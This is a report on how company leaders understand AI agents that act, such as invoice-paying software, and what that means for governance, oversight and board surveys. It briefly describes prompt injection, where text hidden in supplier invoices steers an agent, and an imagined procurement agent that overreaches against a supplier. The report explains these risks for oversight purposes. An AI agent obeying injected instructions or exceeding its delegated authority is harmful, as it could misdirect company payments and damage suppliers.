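# How boards and business leaders understand AI that acts, and what this means for company risk

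## What is the difference between AI that predicts and AI that acts?

Companies have used artificial intelligence for decades to estimate whether a card payment is fraudulent, whether a borrower will repay, or how much stock a shop will sell next week. These systems return an answer and stop. Newer systems carry out whole tasks. They read an email, look up an order, change a record and send money, and a person may see none of this until afterwards. This changes what can go wrong in a company and who has to watch for it, so it concerns the directors and managers responsible for the company as much as the engineers who build the software.

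A *prediction service* is an AI system that returns an estimate, score, label or draft, and a person or another process then decides whether to use it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and changes things outside itself, using tools and accounts that the company gives it. An *embedded agent* is an agent that has standing access to a company's systems and forms part of its routine operations. Other publications use these terms more loosely. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. The framework uses "agentic AI" for systems with one or more agents, while the OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, generally uses it only for several agents working together.

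### One invoice, handled three ways

Suppose a manufacturer receives an emailed invoice from a company that sells it spare parts.

In the oldest arrangement, a model compares an invoice with past ones and returns a fraud score. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, looks at the score, perhaps phones the supplier, and then decides whether to pay or hold the invoice. The model can only change the score the clerk sees. If it gives a forged invoice too low a score, the company loses money only if the clerk then pays. Too high a score on a genuine invoice can lead the clerk to hold it, which delays the supplier's payment.

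An assistant can go further and prepare the paperwork, like the one Microsoft sells with its Business Central accounting software. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it monitors a mailbox, extracts the figures from each PDF invoice and searches the company's records for the supplier by registration number or by similar name and address. When exact matching fails, it runs an AI search through past transactions. It then suggests which account to charge and creates a draft. If it cannot identify the supplier, it stops and requests input. It never posts an invoice to the ledger without a person's approval.

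The clerk still decides whether the company owes the money, but by then the software has picked a supplier, an amount and an account. It can change the company's records, mostly in draft. The risk is that a busy clerk at the end of the month approves a draft that is plausible but wrong, such as one with the right amount but a different supplier with a similar name. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well.

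Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an extra safeguard for unknown suppliers, which carry more risk. The software can fill in a new supplier's record, but the record stays blocked until a person clears it, because companies usually phone a new supplier's finance department to confirm its bank details. The overview also marks some steps of the process that Microsoft intends to make optional over time.

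Given enough autonomy, invoice software becomes an agent that checks each invoice against the order, pays it and files it, without anyone reviewing the invoice before the money leaves. People set the agent's limits in advance, perhaps months earlier, by deciding which suppliers it may pay, up to what sum and on what evidence. The agent can change the bank balance, the ledger and the company's standing with its supplier. A mistake can put money in the wrong account, and the company may not find out until the real supplier calls to ask for payment. If the agent misreads a common invoice layout, it will have repeated the mistake on every invoice of that type.

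Software companies already sell products roughly like this. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* page describes an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates payments. The finance software company Ramp advertises agents that connect each invoice with contracts, purchase orders and approval history, and its technology chief speaks of nearly 100% automation in certain cases. But CPA Practice Advisor's *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents* says the product can process, approve and pay invoices "in as few as three clicks", so a person is still involved. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, reports that some enterprises already run particular payables tasks end to end with minimal human intervention, but warns buyers that real autonomy is less widespread than agentic branding.

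The clerk who approves each payment draft is a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who approves each action before it happens. A supervisor who watches the paying agent's payments and can halt them is a *human on the loop*.

### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. On its own, the model cannot take actions such as making a payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the difference as a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the result, and repeats. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, runs this loop. It turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text for the model.

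The paying agent's goal is a written instruction, such as "pay valid invoices by their due date". The harness passes this to the model with the text of the new invoice. The model returns a request to look up the purchase order, and the harness runs the lookup and passes back the result. If the quantities don't match, the model might then request a search of the mailbox for a credit note. The process continues, in a sequence nobody wrote in advance, until the model returns a payment instruction or a question for a person.

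The lookup, the mailbox search and the payment are the agent's tools. Its memory is information it stores from one invoice to the next, such as a note that this supplier always bills freight separately. Its credentials are the accounts and passwords it needs to use the tools. Microsoft gives its payables software a user identity of its own, so an administrator can set the software's permissions and an auditor can trace its actions.

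The AI developer Anthropic gives a similar example in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. An employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again. A fixed script would have failed at that point. The agent's ability to adapt to what it reads also creates a weakness, because outsiders write invoices and the harness feeds their text straight to the model. Anthropic describes attacks, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in such text to steer the agent.

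Loops are old, and Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation all have them. In their account, language-model agents differ in being more general, so one system can switch from invoices to contracts to computer code.

### Four scales

AI that predicts, such as a fraud-scoring model, and AI that acts, such as an agent that makes payments, differ by degree. A company can describe a system more precisely than either label does by rating it on four scales: how much authority it has to act, how much access it has to systems and data, how many steps it takes without review, and how easily the company can reverse its actions.

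| | Fraud score | Payment draft | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | None | Creates drafts, which a clerk approves | Pays within limits |
| Access | Reads invoices | Reads the mailbox, writes drafts and supplier records | Reads orders and mail, writes to the ledger, sends payments |
| Steps without review | One | Several, up to the draft | All, unless it stops to ask |
| Reversibility | Clerk ignores the score | Clerk corrects the draft | Company has to ask for its money back |

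None of these scales measures how advanced the system is, and a simple system can have more power over a company than an advanced one. A rule a few lines long, with no AI in it, can commit the company's money all day by paying every invoice under a fixed sum that matches a purchase order. The system that the Singaporean bank OCBC built for its private banking arm, one of IMDA's case studies, does a much harder job. It reads tax submissions, annual reports and property documents, and drafts a memo on where a client's wealth came from. But it has no authority to decide anything about credit or about taking on the client.

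*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. A company that buys a system based on benchmark scores therefore learns little about how much it will do unasked.

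Feng and colleagues describe five roles for the user, which differ in how much the agent does without review: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or is about to take a consequential action. An observer can read a log of the agent's actions and switch the agent off. "Human in the loop" in a sales brochure can therefore mean that a person approves every action or only one in forty, so a buyer has to ask which.

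People also drift along this scale without anyone deciding they should. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and seem to have stayed alert. This probably doesn't carry over to a payments department, because a misdirected payment may go unnoticed for weeks, whereas in software, as Reid and colleagues observe, errors show up quickly and a program can check the output.

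Averages are most misleading about reversibility. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its models, and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and almost half of them were software engineering. The irreversible share would be much higher for a payables agent, because IMDA counts making payments among the irreversible actions that call for human approval, along with sending communications and permanently deleting data.

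Companies can decide task by task how much an agent may do on its own. Dayos, an automation firm described in IMDA's framework, scored each type of internal IT request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

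Companies can also limit which systems an agent can access. The drug company MSD, another of the case studies, by default confines agents built into its suppliers' software to that software, so they cannot access MSD's other systems.

### Who does what in a company

A company needs people to choose these settings and to check them. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, agrees how much risk the company will accept (its risk appetite) and authorizes management to run the business within limits. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the controls around them, and some boards have a separate committee for risk or technology. Executives turn the board's limits into policy, such as rules on who may approve payments of what size. Business units do the work. In the invoice case, the finance department would run the agent, and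 its head would be responsible for what the agent pays.

Risk and compliance staff are somewhat independent of the business units, and internal audit is more so. This arrangement is usually called the "three lines", after a model whose July 2026 revision appears on the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position* page. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), managers and operating staff own the risks of their daily work, specialist functions advise, monitor and challenge them, and internal audit gives independent assurance. Internal audit reports to the board so that the managers it examines cannot pressure it.

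The fraud score requires little change to this division of labour, because an employee with a payment limit stands between the software and the bank. The paying agent has its own payment limit. Companies normally give such delegated authority, meaning power to act for the company within limits, to people. IMDA advises that employees should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, and that companies should record each delegation. It expects boards and senior executives to define what agents may be used for, what data they may access, and how problems are escalated.

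It is less clear whether leaders see the matter this way. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues describe executives as having long assumed that tools automate tasks and people make decisions. That assumption is a mental model, a simplified picture of how a system works that a person uses to decide what to expect from it and what to check. This one fits the fraud score well. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, Sharma argues that boards are now handing decision rights to autonomous systems while keeping forms of governance built for human judgement. This is a hypothesis that still needs evidence, because Sharma's main illustration is an imagined procurement agent that bargains so hard that it ruins a critical supplier.

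Do leaders govern agents as if they were prediction services, checking the model's accuracy and trusting a person to catch the remaining errors? If so, does this harm the company, or do payment limits and bank reconciliations protect it regardless of how directors understand agents?

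## Why did leaders come to think of AI as a prediction service?

For most of the time companies have used AI, they were right to see it as a prediction service. A bank's credit model estimated how likely an applicant was to default, and a loan officer or a cut-off score determined whether the applicant got the loan. A retailer's model forecast next month's sales of winter coats, and a buyer placed the order. A card company's fraud model scored each payment, and the company blocked payments that scored above a limit set by managers.

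The oversight developed for these systems suited them. A bank can compare the defaults its model predicted with those that later occur, and compare error rates across groups of applicants to look for bias. It can repeat these checks every quarter in case the model has become less accurate. If the model does badly, the bank can move the cut-off or send applications back to loan officers. Directors could cover most of what mattered by asking how accurate the model was and who made the decision.

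Often, though, no employee looks at a payment before it is accepted or refused, because the card company has to respond within seconds. People made the decision earlier, when they chose the threshold for refusing payments. So "AI predicts and people decide" was a simplification even in fraud detection, but a fairly safe one, because the software could do only what the rule allowed.

### Cheap prediction

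Three economists at the University of Toronto, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, gave managers the best-known version of this idea in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They had watched start-ups at the university's Creative Destruction Lab, many of which claimed to do AI. In the UX Magazine interview *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, Gans recalls that they wanted to take an exciting term and "make it completely boring". They saw behind the hype an advance in statistics that had made computer prediction much better and cheaper. They used "prediction" to mean using existing data to fill in missing information.

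Their argument starts from what happens when the price of an input falls sharply. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), an article that preceded the book, compares AI with semiconductors, which made arithmetic cheap. People did more of the arithmetic they already did, such as accounting, and then used it for things that nobody had thought of as arithmetic, such as photography. Digital cameras became more valuable and film chemicals less so. The economists likewise expected companies to use more prediction, recast other problems as prediction, and place a higher value on human judgement, which they thought would complement it. By judgement they mean working out what each possible outcome is worth.

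Suppose a fraud model gives a $500 payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs the card company $25 on average. Blocking it has a 95% chance of turning away a genuine customer. If turning away a genuine customer costs the company only a $2 phone call, blocking costs $1.90 on average and the company should block the payment. If some of those customers cancel their cards and the average cost is $40, blocking costs $38 and the company should let the payment through. The model's prediction is the same in both cases. Even with a better model, someone at the company has to know how much it costs to turn away a genuine customer.

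The advice to managers followed from this. *Cheap Prediction*, an extract from the book, says that predictions are everywhere in business, often hidden as inputs to decisions. It advises managers to find them, use machines where machines predict better, and invest in people's judgement, setting the pace of these changes by how fast the technology arrives.

The products on sale at the time fitted this advice. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe software from Blue J Legal that predicted how a court would treat a tax question, with a claimed accuracy of 90%, and left the decision to a lawyer. Google's Smart Reply suggested three answers to an email, and the user could pick one or write another. The economists had looked at several hundred AI start-ups and seen very few building products that unambiguously replaced workers. It was therefore fairly accurate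 for a director in 2019 to conclude that AI gave advice and left decisions to people.

The economists had always allowed for AI that does more than predict. The 2016 article discusses self-driving cars, in which software predicts what a human driver would do and the car then does it. One reader commented that a machine that predicts people's actions replaces their judgement rather than making it more valuable. The 2019 paper partly answers this by arguing that once a company has automated a prediction, it may be worth automating the decision too, especially where a machine reacts faster than a person. But somebody must be able to specify in advance what to do for each possible prediction, so most machine decisions were kept to a simple binary choice, such as accepting or rejecting a credit application.

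Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's technical papers are less reassuring about human judgement than their popular work. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018) argues that how better prediction affects the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible. Another of their papers shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have produced a better decision. This can be sensible if a person's time costs more than the occasional mistake, but a company can't assume people will stay involved wherever they would improve a decision.

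*From prediction to transformation* (2022) argues that when predictions become very accurate, decision rights move to wherever judgement is still needed, which can change who decides and when. A later paper, *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, deals with fixed rules. In the interview, Gans gives the example of a person who always carries an umbrella because they have no forecast. With a good forecast, they can decide each morning. Companies have many similar rules, such as requiring two signatures on every large payment. Better prediction gives managers a reason to drop these rules, even though they also limit losses.

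Gans still describes large language models as prediction because they predict the next fragment of text, and this is true of the model inside an agent. But in the invoice example, the harness turns the predicted text into a bank payment. Nobody has written down what should happen for every text the model could produce, so the paying agent doesn't meet the 2019 paper's condition for automating a decision, as the credit rule did. Describing AI as prediction therefore remains defensible as economics, but it is a poor guide to what a board should check.

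### How people read a new technology

Research from the early 1990s on office software helps explain how an idea like AI as a prediction service can outlast the systems it described. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993; journal version 1994) uses "technological frame" for the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand a technology in their organisation. A frame is roughly a mental model that a group shares. Engineers, managers and users tend to have different frames, and Orlikowski and Gash expect difficulty and conflict where these differ on important points.

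The study examines a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees, under the pseudonym Alpha. The firm had bought Lotus Notes, an early program for sharing documents and holding discussions across a company. Orlikowski studied one large office for five months in 1991, before and after the software arrived, and conducted 91 interviews there and at the firm's headquarters and technology offices.

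The chief information officer had seen a demonstration and decided within an hour that Notes was a breakthrough. The chairman approved the purchase, and no other senior consultant or manager took part in the decision. The technology staff installed thousands of copies without a pilot or formal evaluation. They kept training short, partly because the vendor marketed Notes as something people could teach themselves. The consultants interpreted Notes in terms of what they already had. One asked whether it was a new version of the spreadsheet 1-2-3, and another called it "big email". They used it mostly for email, although the firm had bought it so that they would share expertise.

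The two groups also disagreed about risk. The information officer thought the firm's existing norms on client confidentiality would extend to the new system, and said, "Notes does not raise any new issues." Consultants worried about who could read client data, whether a colleague might rely on an out-of-date memo, and whether a court could demand the databases in a malpractice suit. Something similar could happen with agents if a technology department decides that the existing software policy covers them without asking the people liable for the results.

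However, the case doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the disappointing results. Alpha promoted its consultants or pushed them out, and they worked to tight client schedules. One manager had worked 600 hours of overtime that year. Whatever they thought Notes was for, consultants had little reason to use their spare time to write down their expertise for colleagues. Orlikowski and Gash accept that a full explanation must include reward systems and career paths as well as frames.

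Later researchers have cited the theory far more than they have tested it. *Making Sense of Technological Frames*, a 2004 review by Davidson and Pai, found 52 citations of the paper in one index but only eight published studies, across all its searches, that applied the theory. Six of the eight described frames at a single moment, so they couldn't show how frames change. In one study at an elevator company, the researchers blamed mismatched frames for users' dissatisfaction with computer support, but their analysis didn't support this. Davidson and Pai point out that researchers had not examined their assumption that mismatches do harm, and that differences may sometimes be harmless or even useful.

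*A social representations perspective on information systems implementation* (Gal and Berente, 2008) later proposed replacing the theory with a different account of how groups form shared ideas. *Inconsistent and Incongruent Frames During IT-enabled Change* (Young, Mathiassen and Davidson, 2016) studied a mobile phone company that was automating its sales process, and concluded that contradictions within a group matter as much as differences between groups. Alpha's technology staff had shown one such contradiction when they said Notes would transform the business but measured its success by counting users and servers.

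Frames may also be hard to change on purpose. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap. Half received ordinary training in Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a software tool, and the others received training that presented it as a "thought partner". Beliefs changed more in the thought-partner group, but the researchers think that group was probably recovering from the effects of an earlier task, in which it had to follow an awkward procedure. One training session seems unlikely to do much to change assumptions that people have held for years.

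The theory therefore helps describe how people interpret new software in terms of software they already know, but it is much weaker evidence that a wrong interpretation loses a company money.

### Buying and approving agents as software

A company's routines, such as purchasing, can lead it to keep treating AI as a prediction service even if its executives no longer think of it that way. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham et al., 2025) observes that technology executives choose vendors and infrastructure while other executives deal with markets and people. If a company buys an agent through the technology department, as Alpha bought Notes, the buyers will compare price, security and compatibility with existing systems. They don't normally set payment limits, and the finance director, who does, may hear about the agent late.

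Directors often learn about a product from the company selling it. In presentations, vendors show the product working and have little reason to discuss what happens when it pays the wrong supplier or how long it takes to stop it. APRA, the Australian financial regulator, has raised concerns about boards' reliance on such presentations.

Approval forms probably also encourage leaders to see AI as a prediction service. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators described a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A form based on that description will have spaces for data sources, accuracy and, more recently, bias. Staff who fill it in for an AI agent that pays invoices will record how often the agent reads an invoice correctly, but they may never record which bank accounts it can use, what it can do without approval, or who can switch it off. This is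 an inference from the guidance, as there is little direct research on companies' approval forms.

Legal definitions also encourage leaders to see AI as a prediction service, though less strongly. The EU AI Act defines an AI system largely by the outputs it infers from its inputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition can cover agents because it includes decisions, but a list of outputs doesn't specifically remind a compliance officer to ask about passwords and permissions.

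Some agents never go through approval because they arrive inside products that the company approved years ago. Ransbotham and colleagues found that vendors are adding agent features to their existing products, so companies end up with agents before they have worked out how to manage them. Margery Connor, Chevron's chief data and analytics officer, told them that because the company had standardized on a single vendor's platform, more than half its workforce had access to AI tools "and, by extension, access to agentic AI". Similarly, a customer that approved Microsoft's accounting product as a ledger may have no procedure for approving it again when its payables software starts to draft payments.

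This is the easiest of these routines to fix. A company can require a new approval whenever an update lets software take a new kind of action, even if it isn't buying anything.

### From chat assistants to agents

The first wave of generative AI did little to change the older view. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and many companies spent 2023 trying out chat assistants. In the UX Magazine interview, Gans describes people asking an assistant for a letter, for example, and then deciding whether it is good enough to send. The assistant returned a draft instead of the credit model's number, but a person still decided what to do with it. An executive who used one every day could become more confident that AI works this way.

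AI agents soon followed. Ransbotham and colleagues surveyed 2,102 people in 116 countries in spring 2025 for MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG.

| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Organisation uses traditional AI | 72% |
| Organisation uses generative AI | 70% |
| Organisation uses agentic AI | 35% |
| Organisation plans to use agentic AI soon | 44% |
| AI systems work independently from humans now | 14% |
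| AI systems have decision-making authority now | 10% |

Agentic AI took two years to reach 35%, while generative AI took three to reach its share. These figures need some caution because BCG sponsored the research and sells advice on adopting AI. The survey's count of organisations using traditional AI also includes pilots, so the 35% may well include many companies that are only trying an agent out. The answers on authority better show how far agents had got. Respondents expected these answers to change fast, to 39% for independent working and 35% for decision-making authority within three years. BCG adds that 47% of respondents had no strategy for what to do with AI.

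Comparable figures for 2026 are harder to find. In January 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who also co-founded the company Workhelix, wrote in Time that 2025 had planted the seeds of a profound transformation and that people would eventually command "fleets of AI agents" (Brynjolfsson, 2026), but this is mostly a forecast. Forrester found that payables departments at some companies routinely use agents for some tasks, which is probably a fair picture of agent use more widely in 2026.

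In the 2025 survey, 76% of respondents said they view agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool, which seems to contradict the idea that leaders still see AI as a prediction service. Other views of AI were clearly available by then. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts. It found ideas of AI that ranged from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker. Economists were slower to change their view. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), they have largely studied AI as a tool that companies incorporate into production.

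But an executive can call an agent a coworker in a survey and then approve it on a form designed for credit models. Alpha's technology staff were similarly inconsistent. The form probably affects a company's exposure to loss more than the survey answer does, because it determines what anyone checks before the agent starts work.

### Companies that already ran software that acts

The problem with this explanation is that software was acting without approval long before language models. Trading firms have for decades let programs send orders to exchanges without anyone approving each one, and some boards know how badly this can go, as when Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in a morning in 2012. Automatic controllers in refineries and power stations have been opening valves and cutting fuel for even longer. So it can't be true that directors in general had never encountered software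 that acts.

Leaders may have encountered systems that act, but under names other than AI. A bank treats its trading programs as part of market and operational risk, and a chemical company treats its controllers as part of plant safety, so neither had much reason to call them AI or send them to the people who review credit models. A bank could easily put order limits and an off switch on its trading programs while its AI committee asks only about accuracy.

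The lesson from the older systems is also limited because engineers could largely anticipate the situations those systems would face. In 2016, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb noted that autonomous vehicles had until recently worked only in controlled places such as warehouses and factories, where programmers could write a rule for each situation. Most plant controllers work this way, as do simpler trading programs. Engineers can list what the software might do and test it. They can't do that for an agent that chooses its next step based on whatever a supplier writes. Caps on the size of each action do carry over to agents, and so does a shutdown mechanism that works independently of the system it shuts down.

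If past experience shapes how leaders govern agents, banks with trading desks and companies that run chemical plants probably set tighter limits on their agents than retailers or law firms do. Nobody seems to have compared them. A comparison would help show whether directors think of AI as a prediction service because of their own experience or because of the forms their companies use.

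## What do directors, executives and compliance officers believe now?

Company leaders have answered many surveys about AI since 2025. Consulting, accounting and technology firms paid for most of these surveys, which usually asked leaders to describe themselves or their companies. Very few asked whether leaders think their AI predicts or acts, so the evidence on that has to come from related questions, such as whether an agent is more like a coworker or a tool, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

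### Executives

In the 2025 survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 76% of respondents chose "coworker" over "tool". This question comes closest to measuring how business leaders understand AI that acts, and BCG put the result near the top of its announcement as a finding about executives. But a person might choose "coworker" because the software writes in full sentences, or because it finishes jobs without step-by-step instructions. Only the second reason concerns acting, and a person could have either reason without knowing which accounts the software can use.

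The label was also popular before companies had many agents. In the 2022 study in the same series, a survey of 1,741 managers, BCG reported that 60% of employees saw AI as a coworker and not a job threat. But 66% of respondents said they used AI minimally or not at all. When shown examples such as calendar schedulers and customer-relationship software, 43% of this group acknowledged using such products at least sometimes. So more than a quarter of the whole sample had not recognised AI in software they already used, and some of them probably called it a coworker. The change from 60% to 76% doesn't show a trend, because the earlier figure contrasts a coworker with a threat and the later one contrasts it with a tool.

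Other answers from 2025 are closer to the older view of AI. Asked what role AI then played in their organisation, 26% of respondents said assistant and only 11% said colleague. For the role they expected within three years, the figures were 61% and 35%. Many who chose "coworker" may therefore have been describing what they expected agents to become. That would also fit the finding that only 10% said AI systems had decision-making authority.

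Of respondents at companies that used agents extensively, 79% reported investing in AI that generates insights for a person to use in a decision, and 54% in AI that "decides and implements". Leaders at these companies are unlikely to believe that AI only predicts, but some of the study's interviews suggest they may still oversee both kinds of system in the same way. Margery Connor of Chevron said that the company always has a human in the loop "to review and analyze the output". That works well for a forecast or a draft, but it comes too late if an agent has already sent a payment. Another leader in the study, by contrast, spoke of taking humans out of the loop for some low-risk uses.

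The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) tried to test what executives know instead of asking them to rate themselves. In summer 2025 it surveyed 975 top executives in 21 countries who had some responsibility for AI at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. It asked them to identify the right controls for five AI risks. According to the technology news site digit.fyi, 12% got all five right. Chief information and technology officers did best, with around a quarter getting all five right, compared with 11% of chief risk officers.

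The typical respondent may still have known most of the answers, because an executive with a two-in-three chance of answering each question correctly would get all five right only 13% of the time. The chief risk officers' score is also weak evidence about them as a group. With ten or eleven roles in the sample, EY probably surveyed fewer than a hundred of them, so a one-point difference from the average is about one person.

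IT Brief Asia reports that 87% of executives in the same survey said their organisations had controls on what agents are permitted to do. So the idea that agents need limits is widespread, at least among executives who answer surveys about responsible AI. The figure doesn't show whether the limits are sensible or whether software enforces them, and some executives might have counted a sentence in a staff policy as a control.

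The best evidence that executives distinguish agents from earlier AI comes from a survey for IBM (2026), which sells AI and software for governing it. Between September 14 and 24, the survey firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). Overall, 54% said they govern generative AI tools and agentic systems as distinct risk categories with separate frameworks, and another 38% said they use one core framework with additional controls for agents.

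That makes 92% who say they treat agents differently, which suggests that most executives don't see an agent as just another chat assistant. However, only 35% said they were running agentic AI in production, so at least 57% of respondents must have been describing rules for agents that their company was not yet running in production. Only 37% said their governance was designed to scale as they deploy more agents. Many of these frameworks have probably had little use so far, and finding every agent a framework should apply to is much harder than writing the framework.

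### Boards

Directors have less direct contact with AI systems than executives do, and survey questions for directors mostly cover how much they know about AI and how often they discuss it.

BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 351 chief executives and 274 directors at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Private companies accounted for 76% of respondents, so the results may not describe the boards of listed ones. Asked to assess their level of AI understanding in their current board position, 75% of directors put themselves level with their peers or ahead of them. Because this is only a comparison, a director who knows very little about agents can truthfully claim to be level with others who also know very little, so the result doesn't necessarily show complacency.

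More than a third of the chief executives agreed that their board overestimates what AI can replace and fails to see where it could realistically support human experts, though a similar share disagreed. About 60% agreed that their board was rushing AI transformation. One chief executive, when asked what they wished their board would do differently, wanted directors to "become more educated on what is currently available versus the marketing hype". Some directors wanted chief executives to be more bullish about AI.

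If the chief executives are right, these directors overrate how reliably the software acts. They know that it acts, since they think it can replace the accounts payable department, and their overconfidence is likely to lead to pressure to remove the clerk who approves the payments. A director who still thinks of the software as a prediction service, such as a fraud score, would make the opposite mistake of never asking what payments it can make.

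But the survey shows what chief executives think of their boards, not whether the boards are wrong. Chief executives have reasons to complain about impatient directors. They told BCG that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on hitting targets for AI returns, while directors put it at 27%. AI has also improved considerably since March, so a board that seemed too hopeful then may have been less wrong than its chief executive believed.

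BCG also suggests that directors who know less about AI are in more of a hurry because they fear missing out. The evidence for this looks very thin. Its chart shows directors who are "uncertain of their AI knowledge", and only 2% of the 274 directors, or about five people, gave that answer. The chart's percentages are 40, 20 and 40, which is consistent with a group of five.

Directors of listed American companies are more modest about their boards. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September, covered about 600 of them. Asked to name up to three skills their board needed to strengthen, 71% chose AI. This is consistent with BCG's result, because a director can be level with other directors while all of them need to learn more. Yet only 27% said specialised expertise, in AI or anything else, was very important in choosing the next board member, while 81% said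 this of fit with the board's culture.

PwC also asked which AI risks most concerned directors, again allowing up to three answers:

| AI-related risk | Share of directors |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property | 69% |
| Large spending on AI that brings no clear return | 44% |
| People leaning too heavily on AI's answers and using their own judgement less | 35% |

The last is the classic worry about a prediction service, that a person will trust its answer too much. None of the three is about software taking unauthorised action, although a director worried about cybersecurity may have in mind an attacker who takes control of an agent. Directors can only choose from the options a survey offers, so their answers are at most a hint about how they picture AI.

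Boards seem to be paying more attention to AI. CIO Dive reports that in PwC's 2025 survey, just over a third of directors said their boards had made AI part of their oversight role, and nearly two in five thought their boards had received too little education on it. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, found in its *Survey Analysis* (2025) that more than 62% of directors set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026), from the accounting firm BDO, reports that boards expect their biggest challenge to be keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies.

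A lower figure has received more publicity. The consulting firm Protiviti and its partner BoardProspects surveyed 772 directors and senior executives in the last quarter of 2025, and asked to what extent the board was integrating AI into its oversight agenda. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) gives the answers:

| How the board handles AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Regular agenda item at every meeting | 26% |
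| Mainly as a topic in strategy setting | 32% |
| Only if management brings it up | 19% |
| Twice a year | 9% |
| Rarely | 13% |
| Not sure | 1% |

Protiviti's press release, *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, attributes the 26% to directors, though the sample also includes executives. Protiviti's report says that AI is an ad hoc topic in more than 40% of organisations, which is true only if discussing it twice a year counts as ad hoc. The report also acknowledges that some respondents may have answered only for the full board and not for its committees, so a company whose audit committee spends an hour on payment agents every quarter might still fall outside the 26%.

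The low figure may also be reasonable for many of these companies. In the same survey, 57% of respondents placed their organisation in the first two of five stages of AI use, where it has at most small projects and pilots. A board that has never seen an agent do anything important has less to worry about, though it also has less experience to learn from. Worry seems to grow with experience, as 56% of respondents at the most advanced companies said concern about managing the risks of AI innovation was a main obstacle, compared with 20% at the least advanced.

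By autumn 2026, eight in ten executives at the large companies in IBM's survey said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, and 40% of those organisations reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. IBM treats this as a sign that governance is lagging, and to some extent it probably is. But an incident that reached only the chief technology officer would count, and so would a data leak or a wrong decision by a credit model. Since only 35% of respondents had agents in production, at least 45% reported an incident at a company without them. Some incidents also need a repair rather than a new policy. For example, if a clerk approved a bad draft because two suppliers have similar names, the company should fix the supplier list. Nordqvist also points out that these are executives' reports and that nobody audited the failures.

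Directors' own use of AI may do little to correct their understanding of it. Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies for the accounting firm Deloitte. Nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled AI for board work, and most respondents were unsure whether their directors used it. Boards that did use it mainly had it summarise papers, review reports and prepare questions. In each of these uses, the software returns text and a person decides what to do with it, so a director could use AI for years without seeing an agent change a record.

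### Business unit leaders

Business unit heads are the most directly responsible for the agents their units run, but surveys seldom report their views separately. Most of the evidence about these managers comes from technology executives, who have their own reasons to complain when colleagues buy software without consulting them.

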